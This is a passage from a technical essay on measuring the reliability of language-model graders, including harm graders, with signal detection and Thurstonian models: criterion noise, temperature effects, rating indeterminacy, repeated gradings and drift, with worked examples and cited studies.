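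The many-facet model fitted the essay scores poorly. Its infit statistics, which should be near 1, were between 0.11 and 0.78, a sign that the five scores for an essay depended too closely on one another. Sunkavalli kept the model only as a "descriptive projection" and checked the offsets against simple averages. The misfit did point to a repair, which is its purpose in the Rasch approach. Six of the grader models had given all five scores in one call, and asking for each score separately roughly halved the median leftover correlation between them, from 0.31 to 0.16.

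Correcting the offset helped, but it removed only part of the error. With 100 human-scored essays as a reference, subtracting each model's average error reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Also adjusting the slope reduced it to 154, but that further improvement is too small to be sure of. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the offset correction and 10% after it, while wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%.

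For a safety grader, the missing discrimination parameter is a more serious problem. Suppose a new version of a grader responds only half as strongly to differences in harm. If the old version flagged 88% of texts at a harm level of 2 logits and 12% of texts at −2, the new one flags 73% and 27%. An analyst who tested only the harmful texts would estimate an offset of +1 and conclude that the grader had raised its threshold for flagging. With only the harmless texts, the estimate would be −1. With an equal mix, the estimate would be zero, and only the fit statistics could show that the grader had become worse at recognizing harm.

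## The case against treating a language model as an observer with criteria

Every model so far, including the Rasch model with its single offset, treats a grader as an observer who places a text on a scale and compares it with boundaries. But nothing in a language model's computation of logits has to correspond to an impression or a criterion, so the equations might summarize a grader's ratings without describing how it produces them. This matters because a developer who concludes that the criterion moved will probably reword the prompt and keep the grader, which is a good plan only if rewording moves the criterion and little else.

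### Temperature as a criterion control

In experiments on people, researchers often move the criterion by changing the rewards. If false alarms are penalized more heavily, people say yes less often but can still tell the stimulus from noise as well as before. Temperature looks like a similar control for a language model, because it changes how logits become answers but not the logits themselves. Cacioli registered this hypothesis before collecting data. If it is right, raising the temperature should move the criterion while AUC stays constant.

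Three small models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its base version without instruction tuning, and Mistral-7B-Instruct) answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2, for 168,000 trials in total. Cacioli counted correct answers as signal and wrong answers as noise. He used the average log probability of the answer's tokens as the impression, and sorted these averages into 20 bins to draw the ROC curves.

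The hypothesis failed. AUC rose by 0.071 to 0.146 between the lowest and highest temperatures, but the planned analysis allowed a change of at most 0.016. The criterion also moved. For the base model on trivia questions, AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86 and the criterion c rose from −2.51 to −1.43, while the share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34%.

Discrimination improved as the answers got worse, probably because each temperature produced a different set of answers. At a low temperature, a wrong answer is the model's best guess and has a high probability. At a temperature of 2, many wrong answers are probably unlikely strings of tokens that are easy to tell from correct ones. This is like changing the pictures in a vision test at the same time as the rewards. The language models also did not set the bin edges, which stayed where they were at a temperature of 1, so the shift in c shows only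 how the log probabilities moved relative to those edges.

A harm grader's text stays the same at every temperature, and so does its true label, so these figures can't tell us what temperature does to harm ratings. For a grader that gives its verdict at once, we can work out the effect from the sampling formula. Let L be the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe". The probability of a flag is then

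$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-L/T)}$$

Suppose a harmful text has an L of 2 and a harmless one has an L of −2:

| Setting | Harmful text flagged | Harmless text flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 88% | 12% | 2.36 | 0 |
| Temperature 2 | 73% | 27% | 1.23 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, both L values lowered by 1 | 73% | 5% | 2.29 | 0.53 |

The last row is a criterion shift, and d' barely changes. It changes at all only because the sampling noise is logistic and the formula for d' assumes a normal curve. Doubling the temperature halves the measured discrimination, the opposite of what happened to AUC in the question-answering experiment. If both texts leaned toward "safe", with L values of −1 and −3, doubling the temperature would also lower c from 1.14 to 0.61, and an analyst would see both a criterion shift and a loss of discrimination.

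So temperature is a poor criterion control for a grader too. This is only a weak objection to the observer model, which does not depend on using temperature to control the criteria. Sampling acts like criterion noise, as the case for noisy criteria showed, and the table gives the effect that more of this noise would have.

A more serious problem is that two normal distributions evidently don't describe these data well. If the impressions are normal, the slope of the z-score plot equals the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the signal. This slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions. Cacioli also estimated the ratio separately by fitting the full model. For Mistral on trivia at a temperature of 1, both figures were 0.57. For the base Llama model, the slope was 0.78, which implies that the signal had the wider spread, but the fitted ratio was 1.17, which implies that the noise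 did.

### Reading the grader's probabilities

Psychologists infer impressions because they can't observe them. With many language models, the developer can see the probability of each possible token and calculate L directly. If a new prompt lowers L by 1 for every text, the criterion has shifted relative to the texts. If it halves every L, the grader has become less responsive to harm. Either change would cut flags on the harmful text in the example above to 73%, but the developer could tell which had happened from the log odds of the two texts.

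Reading probabilities also removes sampling noise, which can be considerable. In an experiment in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), graders scored each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and at least one rating in five differed from the grader's most frequent rating for that response.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, modeled such log odds for panels of graders that choose the better of two answers, A and B. For item i, grader j and condition v, their equation is

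$$\log\frac{p_{ijv}}{1-p_{ijv}} = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_v + \kappa_{jv} + \varepsilon_{ijv}$$

where p is the probability of choosing A. The term q is the strength of the panel's shared preference for A, and a is the grader's discrimination, or how strongly it responds to that preference. The grader's own bias toward A is b. A change of condition adds a shift δ for the whole panel and a further shift κ for each grader, and ε is whatever remains.

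For two of the five benchmarks, Ba and colleagues ran five open-weight models at temperature 0 with a one-token answer and no written reasoning. Each model judged every pair of answers under six conditions, one for each combination of two answer orders and three rubrics. One strict rubric rejected any answer with a material error. To assess how far a panel's verdict could be trusted, Ba and colleagues predicted each grader's preference probability from the other graders' responses. They then combined three warning signs: a predicted preference near 50%, a mismatch between a grader's probability and the predicted one, and sensitivity to the conditions.

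The resulting risk score separated wrong verdicts from right ones with an average AUC of 0.70 across the five benchmarks, compared with 0.67 for the best of four simpler measures. In the half of the items with the lowest risk scores, 14.7% of the verdicts were wrong, compared with 17.4% in the half selected by that simpler measure. In a stricter comparison, limited to items on which the same graders had voted the same way, the votes could not distinguish wrong verdicts from right ones, but the score still had an AUC of 0.69. The probabilities therefore contain useful information that is missing from the verdicts.

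This model omits noisy criteria but keeps most of the other assumptions of the observer account. It still places each item on a hidden scale, and b, δ and κ represent criterion shifts. It also gives each grader one value of a for all conditions, so a new rubric can change only the biases. If the strict rubric made a grader worse at telling good answers from bad, that loss would appear as bias or in the remainder. To tell whether discrimination or bias had changed, a team would need a separate value of a for each condition.

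A token's probability also reflects more than the qualities of the text. In Cacioli's study, the models' own wrong answers often had higher log probabilities than correct answers supplied from outside, apparently because the models' own phrasing was more natural to them. Numerical reports have a similar problem, because models favor certain numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. The models still preferred round numbers on irregular scales, and their reports still clustered near the top when the scale started at 60.

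Dai and Wang suggest that a tendency to produce certain number tokens shapes these reports as much as self-evaluation does. They didn't study harm ratings, but a grader using a scale from 0 to 100 could well have the same tendency. A threshold model can fit it by placing the boundaries on either side of 90 far apart and those on either side of 91 close together. The fitted criteria would then partly reflect which numbers the grader tends to produce, regardless of the harm it is rating.

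### Graders that reason before they answer

When a grader writes an explanation e before its rating R, the full probability of the rating is

$$P(R \mid \text{text}) = \sum_e P(e \mid \text{text})\; P(R \mid e, \text{text})$$

A single run shows only how likely each rating is given the one explanation written in that run. Suppose half of a grader's explanations conclude that a text is dangerous and lead to an 8 with 98% probability, while the other half conclude that it is harmless fiction and lead to a 2 with the same probability. Each run would look almost certain, even though the grader would give each rating about half the time across runs.

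Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probability distribution over ratings for a response, on a 9-point scale, averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. They generated only the most likely explanation, so they did not measure the variation between explanations, and the grader's overall uncertainty may have fallen much less than these figures suggest.

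The lost spread helped predict human preferences. Averaging the ratings, weighted by probability, was more accurate than taking the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. With this averaging, Llama-3.1-8B chose the preferred response in 79% of cases on the RewardBench test set without an explanation and 73% with one. On the safety part, the figures were 81% and 73%. For GPT-4o, explanations made little difference on safety, where accuracy was 89.7% without them and 90.3% with them, so the loss of accuracy from reasoning seems to depend heavily on the grader.

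Direct reading does not remove the need for something like an impression when a grader reasons. The grader's explanation varies from run to run and largely determines the rating, much as an impression does in Thurstone's account. Temperature can also change the explanation, so Cacioli's warning about changing stimuli applies more directly to this grader than to a one-token grader. A developer can read each explanation but still has to decide where it belongs on a harm scale.

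### Texts with several defensible ratings

Unlike the earlier objections, this one concerns the scale itself. A thriller that describes how to make a bomb could reasonably be rated harmful under a rule about dangerous information and harmless under a rule about intent. If the rubric doesn't specify which rule applies, both ratings are defensible, and treating one as noise seems wrong.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, model each rater as having a response set, meaning all the ratings the rater considers reasonable for a text. A rater who must give one answer picks it from this set. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers aren't enough to determine how common each response set is unless every possible set has its own answer option.

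Suppose 30% of raters call a comment toxic. Perhaps those 30% see only "toxic" as reasonable and the other 70% see only "not toxic". Or perhaps 60% find both answers reasonable and choose between them at random, while 40% accept only "not toxic". The forced answers are the same, but the share of raters who would accept "toxic" is 30% in one case and 60% in the other. If p is the share who answer "toxic" and β is the share of the remaining raters who would also have accepted it, the total is

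$$p + \beta(1 - p)$$

In the example, β is 0 in the first case and 0.43 in the second. A filter that removes a comment when at least half of raters would accept the label "toxic" would remove this one only in the second case.

Guerdan and colleagues estimated β for five graders on toxicity by asking for both forced answers and response sets. The estimates ranged from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.44 for Mistral Small, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.32. Two graders could therefore have the same view of a comment and still give different forced answers. Raising the assumed β for human raters from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic outputs at a cutoff of one half, presumably because many outputs were just below the cutoff.

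The value of β also affected which grader looked best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most often with people's forced answers. But if β for people was 0.3 or more, Mistral Small made decisions more like theirs, and choosing Claude instead reduced the consistency of those decisions by about a third. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, selecting a grader by its agreement with forced answers gave results up to 31% worse than selecting by response sets.

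These figures depend on assumed β values for people. The existing datasets contained no human response sets, so the experiments tried a range of values based on those of the graders. The size of the problem for human ratings is therefore uncertain, though a team could measure it by collecting both kinds of answers on a small sample of texts. In the simulations, 100 texts were enough to recover most of the benefit.

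The observer model can accommodate some indeterminacy. Suppose a grader has two boundaries on one harm scale. It accepts only "safe" below the lower boundary and only "unsafe" above the upper one, and it chooses between them with equal probability in between. Its forced verdicts would have the same distribution as those of a grader with a single criterion that sits at the lower boundary on half of trials and at the upper one on the rest. Apparent criterion noise could therefore be a stable zone in which either answer is acceptable. Asking for response sets would help distinguish the two.

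The thriller is harder to account for. It is worse than a crude threat with no practical detail if the grader judges information, but better if the grader judges intent. Moving criteria along one scale can't reverse the order of two texts, so if a grader follows one rule on some runs and the other on the rest, the analyst needs two scales or a clearer rubric.

### Predictions that could refute the model

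Defenders of the observer model can reply that a measurement model doesn't have to mirror a mechanism. Thurstone took no position on what his discriminal process was. Cacioli likewise calls the mapping onto language models "functional, not literal" and notes that researchers have applied signal detection theory to medical diagnosis and eyewitness identification. On this view, the model has to predict ratings it wasn't fitted to and keep distinct effects separate, which is a reasonable standard but one that a model can fail.

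If a language model is an observer with criteria, a change meant to affect only the criterion should leave discrimination alone. Cacioli tried system prompts that encouraged liberal or conservative answering. The conservative prompt moved c by only 0.01 to 0.11 and lowered discrimination by 0.11 to 0.25, the reverse of the expected pattern. It also made the models refuse 8% to 11% of questions, so it may have disrupted the task. Rating fixed texts would allow a cleaner test. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), which includes ratings of toxicity, one sentence of the prompt sets the range, format and labels of the scale. Changing that sentence, unlike changing the safety policy, should move the criteria without altering the order of the texts or the relative distances between them.

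Another test of fixed criteria, familiar from memory research, compares ratings with forced choices. When Cacioli had the models choose among four answers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 97.5% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of 3.31, while the estimate from its log probabilities was 1.39. Criterion noise would produce a gap in this direction, but so would wrong options that were easy to rule out, and d' is hard to estimate from scores so close to 100%.

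The same study's most useful result for the observer model compares Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning. On trivia at a temperature of 1, estimated discrimination was almost the same (1.45 and 1.39), while the criterion, c, differed by 0.48. Cacioli concludes that tuning mainly changed the criterion. But AUC, which doesn't assume normal distributions, was 0.84 for the base model and 0.77 for the tuned one. By that measure discrimination fell too, so the conclusion depends on which measure of discrimination is used.

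Rating distributions offer a stricter test. On a 5-point scale, each text supplies four independent proportions, and the fixed-criterion model uses two parameters per text, a mean and a standard deviation. With 20 texts, the model has to fit 80 proportions with 42 free parameters, including the shared criteria, so it could easily fail. If all the standard deviations are equal, two texts could refute it. For example, if one text gets a 3 on 90% of trials, the band for that rating must be wide, and no other text could then split evenly between 1 and 5.

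The corrected law could explain even that pair. If the lowest criterion were extremely noisy, it would be above a very harmful text on almost half of trials, and under Rule 1 the grader would then return a 1 instead of a 5. But every other text far above the other criteria would also have to get a 1 on almost half of trials. If some of those texts got a 5 on nearly every trial, this explanation would fail too.

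A model can pass such tests and still be a poor guide to untested conditions. Cacioli suggests adjusting the temperature when an instruction-tuned model's criterion is too liberal, although the experiment had shown that temperature also changes discrimination.

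## Whether criterion noise can be told apart from noise in the impression

Clearer descriptions of the ratings may steady a grader's criteria but probably won't fix noisy impressions, so it would help to know which kind of noise a grader has. Ordinary ratings can show that one criterion is noisier than another, but noise shared by all the criteria looks almost exactly like noise in the impression. Grading the same texts again helps separate the two less than one might expect, and grading several texts in one call can help more.

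### Only the differences matter

A rating depends on the impression s and the criteria only through the differences between them, Dᵢ = cᵢ − s. This holds for the fixed-criterion model and for all three decision rules in the corrected law. If the impression and the criteria vary independently, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(D_i) = \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_i^2, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(D_i, D_j) = \sigma_s^2 \quad (i \neq j)$$

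Noise in the impression moves the differences between the impression and all the criteria up or down together, because the impression is part of each difference. Noise in a criterion changes only that criterion's difference.

When a grader has only two ratings, "safe" and "unsafe", each rating depends on the difference between its impression and a single criterion, so the ratings reveal only the sum of the two variances. An impression variance of 1 and a criterion variance of 1 give the same flag rates as 2 and 0, or 0 and 2. Benjamin and colleagues illustrate the last case with a judge who has noise only in the criterion. This judge has the same hit and false-alarm rates as one with noisy impressions and a fixed criterion. The full ROC curve doesn't distinguish them either, because both judges produce a straight line with a slope of 1 when it is plotted in z-scores.

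Even on longer scales, a random shift u that moves all the criteria together can't be told apart from impression noise using single ratings, however many there are. If u has variance σᵤ², it adds σᵤ² to every variance and covariance above, just as impression noise of the same variance would.

The fitted standard deviations can set an upper limit on criterion noise. A shift in the criteria affects texts at every harm level, so its variance can't exceed the total variance at the least noisy level. If the fitted standard deviation is 1 for borderline texts but only 0.3 for clearly harmless ones, the shift has a standard deviation of at most 0.3.

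### Comparing d' across cutoffs

Noise that differs between criteria can be detected in the ratings. On a three-point scale, for example, impressions of harmless text might have a mean of 0 and impressions of harmful text a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The lower criterion is fixed at 0, while the upper one varies with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.

At the lower cutoff, 98% of harmful texts and 50% of harmless ones get a higher rating, which gives a d' of 2.0. At the upper cutoff, the figures are 24% and 1.7%, and d' is only 1.41. As long as the criteria rarely cross, the value at each cutoff is

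$$d'_i = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_i^2}}$$

where μ is the distance between the two means. If the criteria were fixed, or all equally noisy, d' would be the same at every cutoff. A simple diagnostic is therefore to compute d' at each cutoff, which means nine values for a 10-point scale, and look for a dip.

Impression noise that differs between harm levels also makes d' vary, but in a regular way. With fixed criteria and a standard deviation of σ₁ for harmful text,

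$$d'_i = \frac{\mu}{\sigma_1} + c_i\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

d' changes linearly with cᵢ. If σ₁ is 1.5 and μ is still 2, d' is 1.33 at a criterion of 0, 1.67 at 1 and 2.33 at 3. A steady rise or fall in d' across the criteria suggests unequal impression noise, while a dip at one criterion suggests that criterion is noisy.

With only two harm levels, even a steady trend is ambiguous, because criterion noise can also rise or fall along the scale. For example, the grader with fixed criteria at 0 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for harmful text is hard to distinguish from a second grader whose impressions all have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 2.33 for harmful text. The second grader's upper criterion is fixed at 3, and its lower criterion has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.44. Under Rule 1, the two graders' rating proportions never differ by more than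 two percentage points. Cabrera and colleagues give a similar example, in which two very different mixtures of noise produce nearly identical ROC curves.

Adding borderline texts helps tell the two kinds of noise apart if their impressions are about as variable as those of harmless texts. On a longer scale, a noisy criterion lowers d' at its own cutoff both when harmless text is compared with borderline text and when it is compared with harmful text. A wide spread in the impressions of harmful text changes d' only in the second comparison.

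The diagnostic still can't measure the total amount of criterion noise. The values of 2.0 and 1.41 show that the variance at the upper cutoff is twice that at the lower one. An impression variance of 1 with criterion variances of 0 and 1 fits this result as well as an impression variance of 0.5 with criterion variances of 0.5 and 1.5. In general, subtracting the same amount from every impression variance and adding it to every criterion variance leaves every d' unchanged.

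Only trials on which the criteria cross could distinguish these cases, because crossing depends only on the criterion noise. In the example, the criteria cross on 0.1% of trials in the first case and 1.7% in the second. Detecting this difference would take very many ratings, and the result would also depend on the decision rule, which determines the rating on those trials.

### How many harm levels and ratings

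The corrected law gives every harm level and every criterion its own mean and standard deviation. With N harm levels and M ratings, that makes 2N + 2(M − 1) parameters. Each harm level supplies M − 1 independent proportions, since the last one follows from the others. Rosner and Kochanski require more proportions than parameters:

$$N(M-1) > 2N + 2(M-1) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (N-2)(M-3) > 4$$

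The second form is easier to use. A five-point scale needs at least five harm levels. A three-point scale is never enough, and neither are two harm levels, because either makes the left side zero. Rosner and Kochanski also say that an experiment needs at least three stimuli and four ratings, but this is only a lower bound, since exactly three stimuli and four ratings fail their condition.

The condition is slightly too strict because it includes the scale's zero and unit among the parameters to estimate. Cabrera and colleagues fix both by giving one stimulus class a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which removes two parameters and changes the requirement to (N − 2)(M − 3) > 2.

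| Ratings on the scale | Harm levels needed, published condition | Harm levels needed, zero and unit fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Never enough | Never enough |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 |

Estimating a mixture of the three decision rules adds two parameters and cancels the gain. With three harm levels on a five-point scale, the number of proportions equals the number of parameters once the zero and unit are fixed. The equations might then have a solution, but no degrees of freedom would remain to test the model.

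Having enough proportions doesn't guarantee that criterion noise can be separated from noise in the impression. If the criteria rarely cross, impression variance and criterion variance still trade off, whatever N and M are. A team with a 10-point scale and five harm levels could have more than enough proportions and still get estimates of criterion noise that depend mostly on the fitting program's starting values.

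The choice of unit can also change which parameter an outside factor appears to affect. In *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, Van Maanen and Miletić (2020) simulated 20 people whose criteria depended on an outside factor. When they fixed the standard deviation of the impressions at 1, the factor correlated strongly with the criterion, as it should have. When they fixed d' at 1 instead, the factor correlated most strongly with the standard deviation.

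A comparison of two grading prompts can mislead in the same way. Suppose a new prompt doubles all the impression noise and changes nothing else. If the analyst sets the standard deviation for harmless text to 1 under both prompts, the distances between harm levels will appear to halve, and every criterion will appear to move toward the harmless mean. An analyst who assumes that the mean impressions stay the same can instead set that standard deviation to 1 under the old prompt only and estimate the noise under the new one.

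### What counts as a trial

In an experiment on people, a trial is usually one presentation of one stimulus. For a language-model grader, a new trial could mean at least three things:

| New trial | What varies | What still varies at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Same text and prompt, new run | Token sampling, including any written explanation | Almost nothing |
| New text at the same harm level | Sampling and differences between texts | Differences between texts |
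| Same text, reworded prompt | Sampling and effects of the wording | Effects of the wording |

Cabrera and colleagues divide the total variance in a way that suits the first two cases:

$$\sigma_T^2 = \sigma_{\text{ext}}^2 + \sigma_E^2 + \sigma_C^2$$

Here σ_ext² is the variance of the part of the impression that repeats with the stimulus, σ_E² is the variance of the random part, and σ_C² is the criterion noise. Repeated runs on the same text vary only through σ_E² and σ_C². Using a new text each time adds σ_ext², which may be the largest of the three for a grader. For example, human raters might put a thriller and a forum post at the same harm level, while the grader consistently rates the forum post as more harmful. An analyst who pools the two texts will count that disagreement as impression noise, and extra runs will not reduce it.

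Rewording the prompt can also cause a shift shared by all texts, for example by making the grader stricter with every one. If a team uses one wording for a month and another the next, this effect appears as a criterion shift between the months, but if the team picks a wording at random for each call, it appears as criterion noise. Because many texts can share a wording, the team can measure the effect directly by grading every text with every wording and comparing the average ratings for each wording.

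At temperature 0, repeated runs have no trial-to-trial noise to divide between the criteria and the impression, but a Thurstonian model fitted to many different texts can still yield noisy criteria. For example, the grader might require more evidence to give a 7 to fiction than to a forum post, but use the same boundary between 2 and 3 for both. The criterion between 6 and 7 would then look noisy in the pooled data, even though every rating was repeatable.

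### Repeated passes

In the double-pass method, psychologists show the same stimuli twice to separate lasting differences between stimuli from random noise. Neri (2018), in *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, used this method in a task where people chose which of two patterns contained a target bar. In each block of 50 trials, the last 25 repeated the first 25 in a new random order. Neri used the share of correct answers and the share of repeated trials with the same answer to estimate how well people could discriminate the patterns before random noise entered, and how large that noise was relative to the variation caused by the stimuli.

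This method treats all random noise as a single late addition, whatever its source. To see what it would show for a grader, suppose that texts at one harm level differ with a variance of 1, and that σ_E² and σ_C² also add up to 1. On two independent runs, the differences between criterion and impression for the same text then have a correlation of

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_{\text{ext}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{ext}}^2 + \sigma_E^2 + \sigma_C^2} = 0.5$$

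If the grader flags half of these texts, it will give the same verdict twice on ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π of them, or 67%. This figure is the same whether the noise is in the impression, the criterion or both, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Cabrera and colleagues reach the same conclusion by counting measurements and unknowns. With one criterion and two stimulus classes, repeated passes yield four measurements, which is too few to determine the five unknowns.

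With more ratings, the points on the scale where a text's rating varies between runs help distinguish criterion noise from noise in the impression. If only the criterion between 6 and 7 is noisy, texts near that boundary will alternate between 6 and 7, while texts near the boundary between 2 and 3 will get the same rating on every run. Noise in the impression would make ratings vary at both boundaries.

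Cabrera and colleagues separate criterion noise from noise in the impression using covariances, which measure how often a rating of 2 on one pass goes with a 2 or a 3 on another. With two harm levels, a 3-point scale gives 10 measurements for estimating 7 parameters, and a 10-point scale gives 108 for 21. The two mixtures of noise with nearly identical ROC curves produced very different covariances, so the team's simulations could recover both kinds of noise.

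Those simulations had a favorable setup, however, because Cabrera and colleagues deliberately placed the criteria close enough together to cross often. If a grader's criteria rarely cross, the ratings of a given text over many independent runs depend only on the sum σ_E² + σᵢ² at each boundary, so the two variances trade off as they do with single ratings. Repeated runs can identify the one boundary that is noisier than the rest, but they can't show whether the noise common to all boundaries comes from the criteria or the impression. They also can't reveal a shared shift that changes with every run.

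Occasional careless answers are another possible source of disagreement. Cabrera and colleagues simulated a judge with fixed criteria who missed the signal through inattention 5% of the time, and their models correctly estimated criterion noise near zero in the typical fit. On their human data, however, a model with attention lapses and fixed criteria predicted new responses about as well as one with noisy criteria. If a grader sometimes ignores part of a long text, those lapses could be just as hard to tell apart from criterion noise.

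The order of the texts matters if the grader makes several passes in one conversation. When a text follows the same neighbor on every pass, any influence from that neighbor repeats too, and the ratings agree more than they should. Shuffling the texts between passes prevents this. The order makes no difference if the grader rates each text in a separate call.

### Several texts in one call

A shared shift becomes measurable when several ratings share it. Suppose a team puts texts A and B in one call and asks for a separate rating of each. If the criteria keep their positions throughout the call, the same shift u enters both ratings, but each text has its own impression noise. For a shift with a standard deviation of 0.5 and impressions with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is

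$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_s^2} = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 1} = 0.2$$

The team has to run the same pair of texts many times, so that lasting differences between texts can't create a correlation. The correlation of 0.2 is for the underlying differences between criterion and impression, and the effect on verdicts is smaller. If the grader flags each text half the time, the two verdicts will match 56% of the time when the texts share a call, compared with 50% when they have separate calls.

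The same design can measure the noise in a single criterion. Two texts near the boundary between 6 and 7 share that criterion's noise, so their ratings should be correlated. The ratings of a text near that boundary and a text near the boundary between 2 and 3 should be uncorrelated unless the criteria move together. Unlike repeated passes, this design doesn't need the criteria to cross, so it can separate criterion noise from noise in the impression without assuming a decision rule.

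This requires the impressions of the two texts to be independent, but texts in one call may influence each other. A grader might repeat the number it has just written, which would look like a shared shift. The contrast effect, in which a text seems milder after very harmful ones, could hide a shared shift. Varying the order of the texts and which texts appear together would help detect these effects. A shared shift should produce a similar correlation for adjacent and distant texts, while the influence of a neighbor would probably weaken with distance.

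These explanations are less distinct for a language model than for a person. With fixed weights and a fixed prompt, nearly all the randomness comes from sampling tokens, so a rating can be correlated with a later one only through text the grader has already written in the call. If the grader begins by writing an interpretation of the scale, that passage can act as a set of criteria for every text it then rates. If it writes only ratings, a correlation means that earlier ratings influenced later ones. A team could test for the passage's effect by keeping the passage fixed and resampling the ratings, which should remove any correlation that came from the passage.

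The design separates noise shared across texts from noise specific to one text. Attributing the shared noise to the criteria is a further assumption, because any shift estimated from ratings alone could be in the impressions instead.

Benjamin and colleagues' design, which collects one judgment per group of words, would be riskier for a harm grader. They also tested a rule under which a single item above the criterion was enough for a "yes", and noted that their method would be invalid if people followed it. A harm grader might well follow that rule, since one bomb recipe is enough to make a batch of texts harmful. Rating each text separately avoids this problem.

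### Slow drift

All these designs assume that the noise starts afresh with every trial or every call. A criterion can also drift slowly. Gupta and Brody (2022), in *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion*, simulated a drift z around a fixed baseline, where t is the trial number and ε is standard normal noise:

$$z_t = (1 - \lambda)\,z_{t-1} + \sigma_d\,\varepsilon_t$$

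They set λ to 0.0005, so half of any deviation remains after about 1,400 trials. At that rate, steps with a standard deviation of 0.01 build up to a long-run standard deviation of 0.32.

Drift in the criterion made the simulated judge seem less sensitive to the stimulus, as ordinary criterion noise would. It also made the judge tend to repeat its last choice, especially after an error, because the criterion stayed on the same side for many trials in a row. This repetition looked like learning from the previous trial, although the model contained no learning.

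Other researchers had proposed a correction for drift. A trial can't influence the one before it, so any apparent influence in that direction must come from drift, and they subtracted it from the apparent influence on the next trial. Gupta and Brody found that this worked when drift was the only process but often failed when past trials also affected choices. For example, they simulated a judge that repeated rewarded choices and ignored failures. After the correction, the judge appeared to switch after failures, even in simulations with no drift. Gupta and Brody recommend fitting drift and the effects of past trials together in one model.

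A grader could drift like this in a long conversation, though not across separate calls. Ratings can also change over weeks if a provider updates the model behind the same name. Grading a fixed set of texts at regular intervals would reveal either kind of drift, because the texts' ratings would move together.

The time between repeated passes also affects the noise estimate. Two passes a few minutes apart share nearly the same drifted criterion, so their agreement overstates how steady the grader is. If the passes are a month apart, the drift between them is counted as noise.

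Drift also undermines the fitting of the corrected law, which treats successive ratings as independent. In 2010, Kochanski and Rosner thought the equation might still apply, citing simulations of criterion-setting theory in which the distribution of the moving criteria was indistinguishable from normal. By 2016 they called fitting "a dubious exercise" when the dependence between responses was more than slight. The later position seems right for graders. Even if the criteria are normally distributed in the long run, a thousand ratings from one long conversation contain less information than a thousand from separate calls, and an analyst who ignores this will be too confident in whichever model fits best.

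## Whether repeated gradings reveal noisy criteria

Language models often give the same text different ratings when they grade it again with the same prompt. In some studies this scatter makes up a large share of the variation in scores, but that may only mean the texts were similar. Scatter of any size can occur even when the criteria are fixed.

### How far ratings move between runs

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) collected an unusually large number of repeated scores. Two graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10, at a temperature of 1. Pooled over both graders, 44.7% of the variance in scores was within questions, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Yagubyan attributes all of this within-question variance to random variation in the graders.

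A second calculation in the same study produces lower noise estimates. The intraclass correlation, the share of variance due to lasting differences between answers, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, which leaves 42% and 23% as noise. The pooled figure of 44.7% is higher than both, although Yagubyan treats them as consistent with it. Grouping the scores by question might explain the excess, because steady differences between a question's two answers, or between the two graders, would then count as noise.

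*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* covers many more texts, with ten ratings of each response. Its twelve graders rated responses to 5,000 prompts at a temperature of 0.7, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. The steadiest graders, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, gave their most frequent rating in 70% to 80% of runs, while Llama 8B and Prometheus-v2 7B did so in only 40% to 50%. The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. On the 10-point scale, the two steadiest graders gave average ratings between 7 and 8 even to the responses that the dataset marks as the worse of a pair.

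When ratings bunch at one end of the scale, repeated gradings can agree even if the grader's impressions are noisy. Suppose the impressions have a standard deviation of 1 for every text. A text whose mean impression is 2 above the criterion between 9 and 10 gets a 10 in 98% of runs, while a text whose mean impression is exactly at that criterion gets a 10 in half of them.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini score 200 samples per task ten times each for *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector. The scores ran from 0 to 1 and covered qualities such as faithfulness to a source. Even at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, the average standard deviation across runs was 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the quality. When three graders from different companies scored the same samples, the standard deviation between graders was 0.100 to 0.221. Dalerci and colleagues describe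 the variance between graders as two to four times as large, but that is the ratio of the standard deviations. The variances differ by a factor of roughly 5 to 17, so replacing the grader changed scores far more than running it again.

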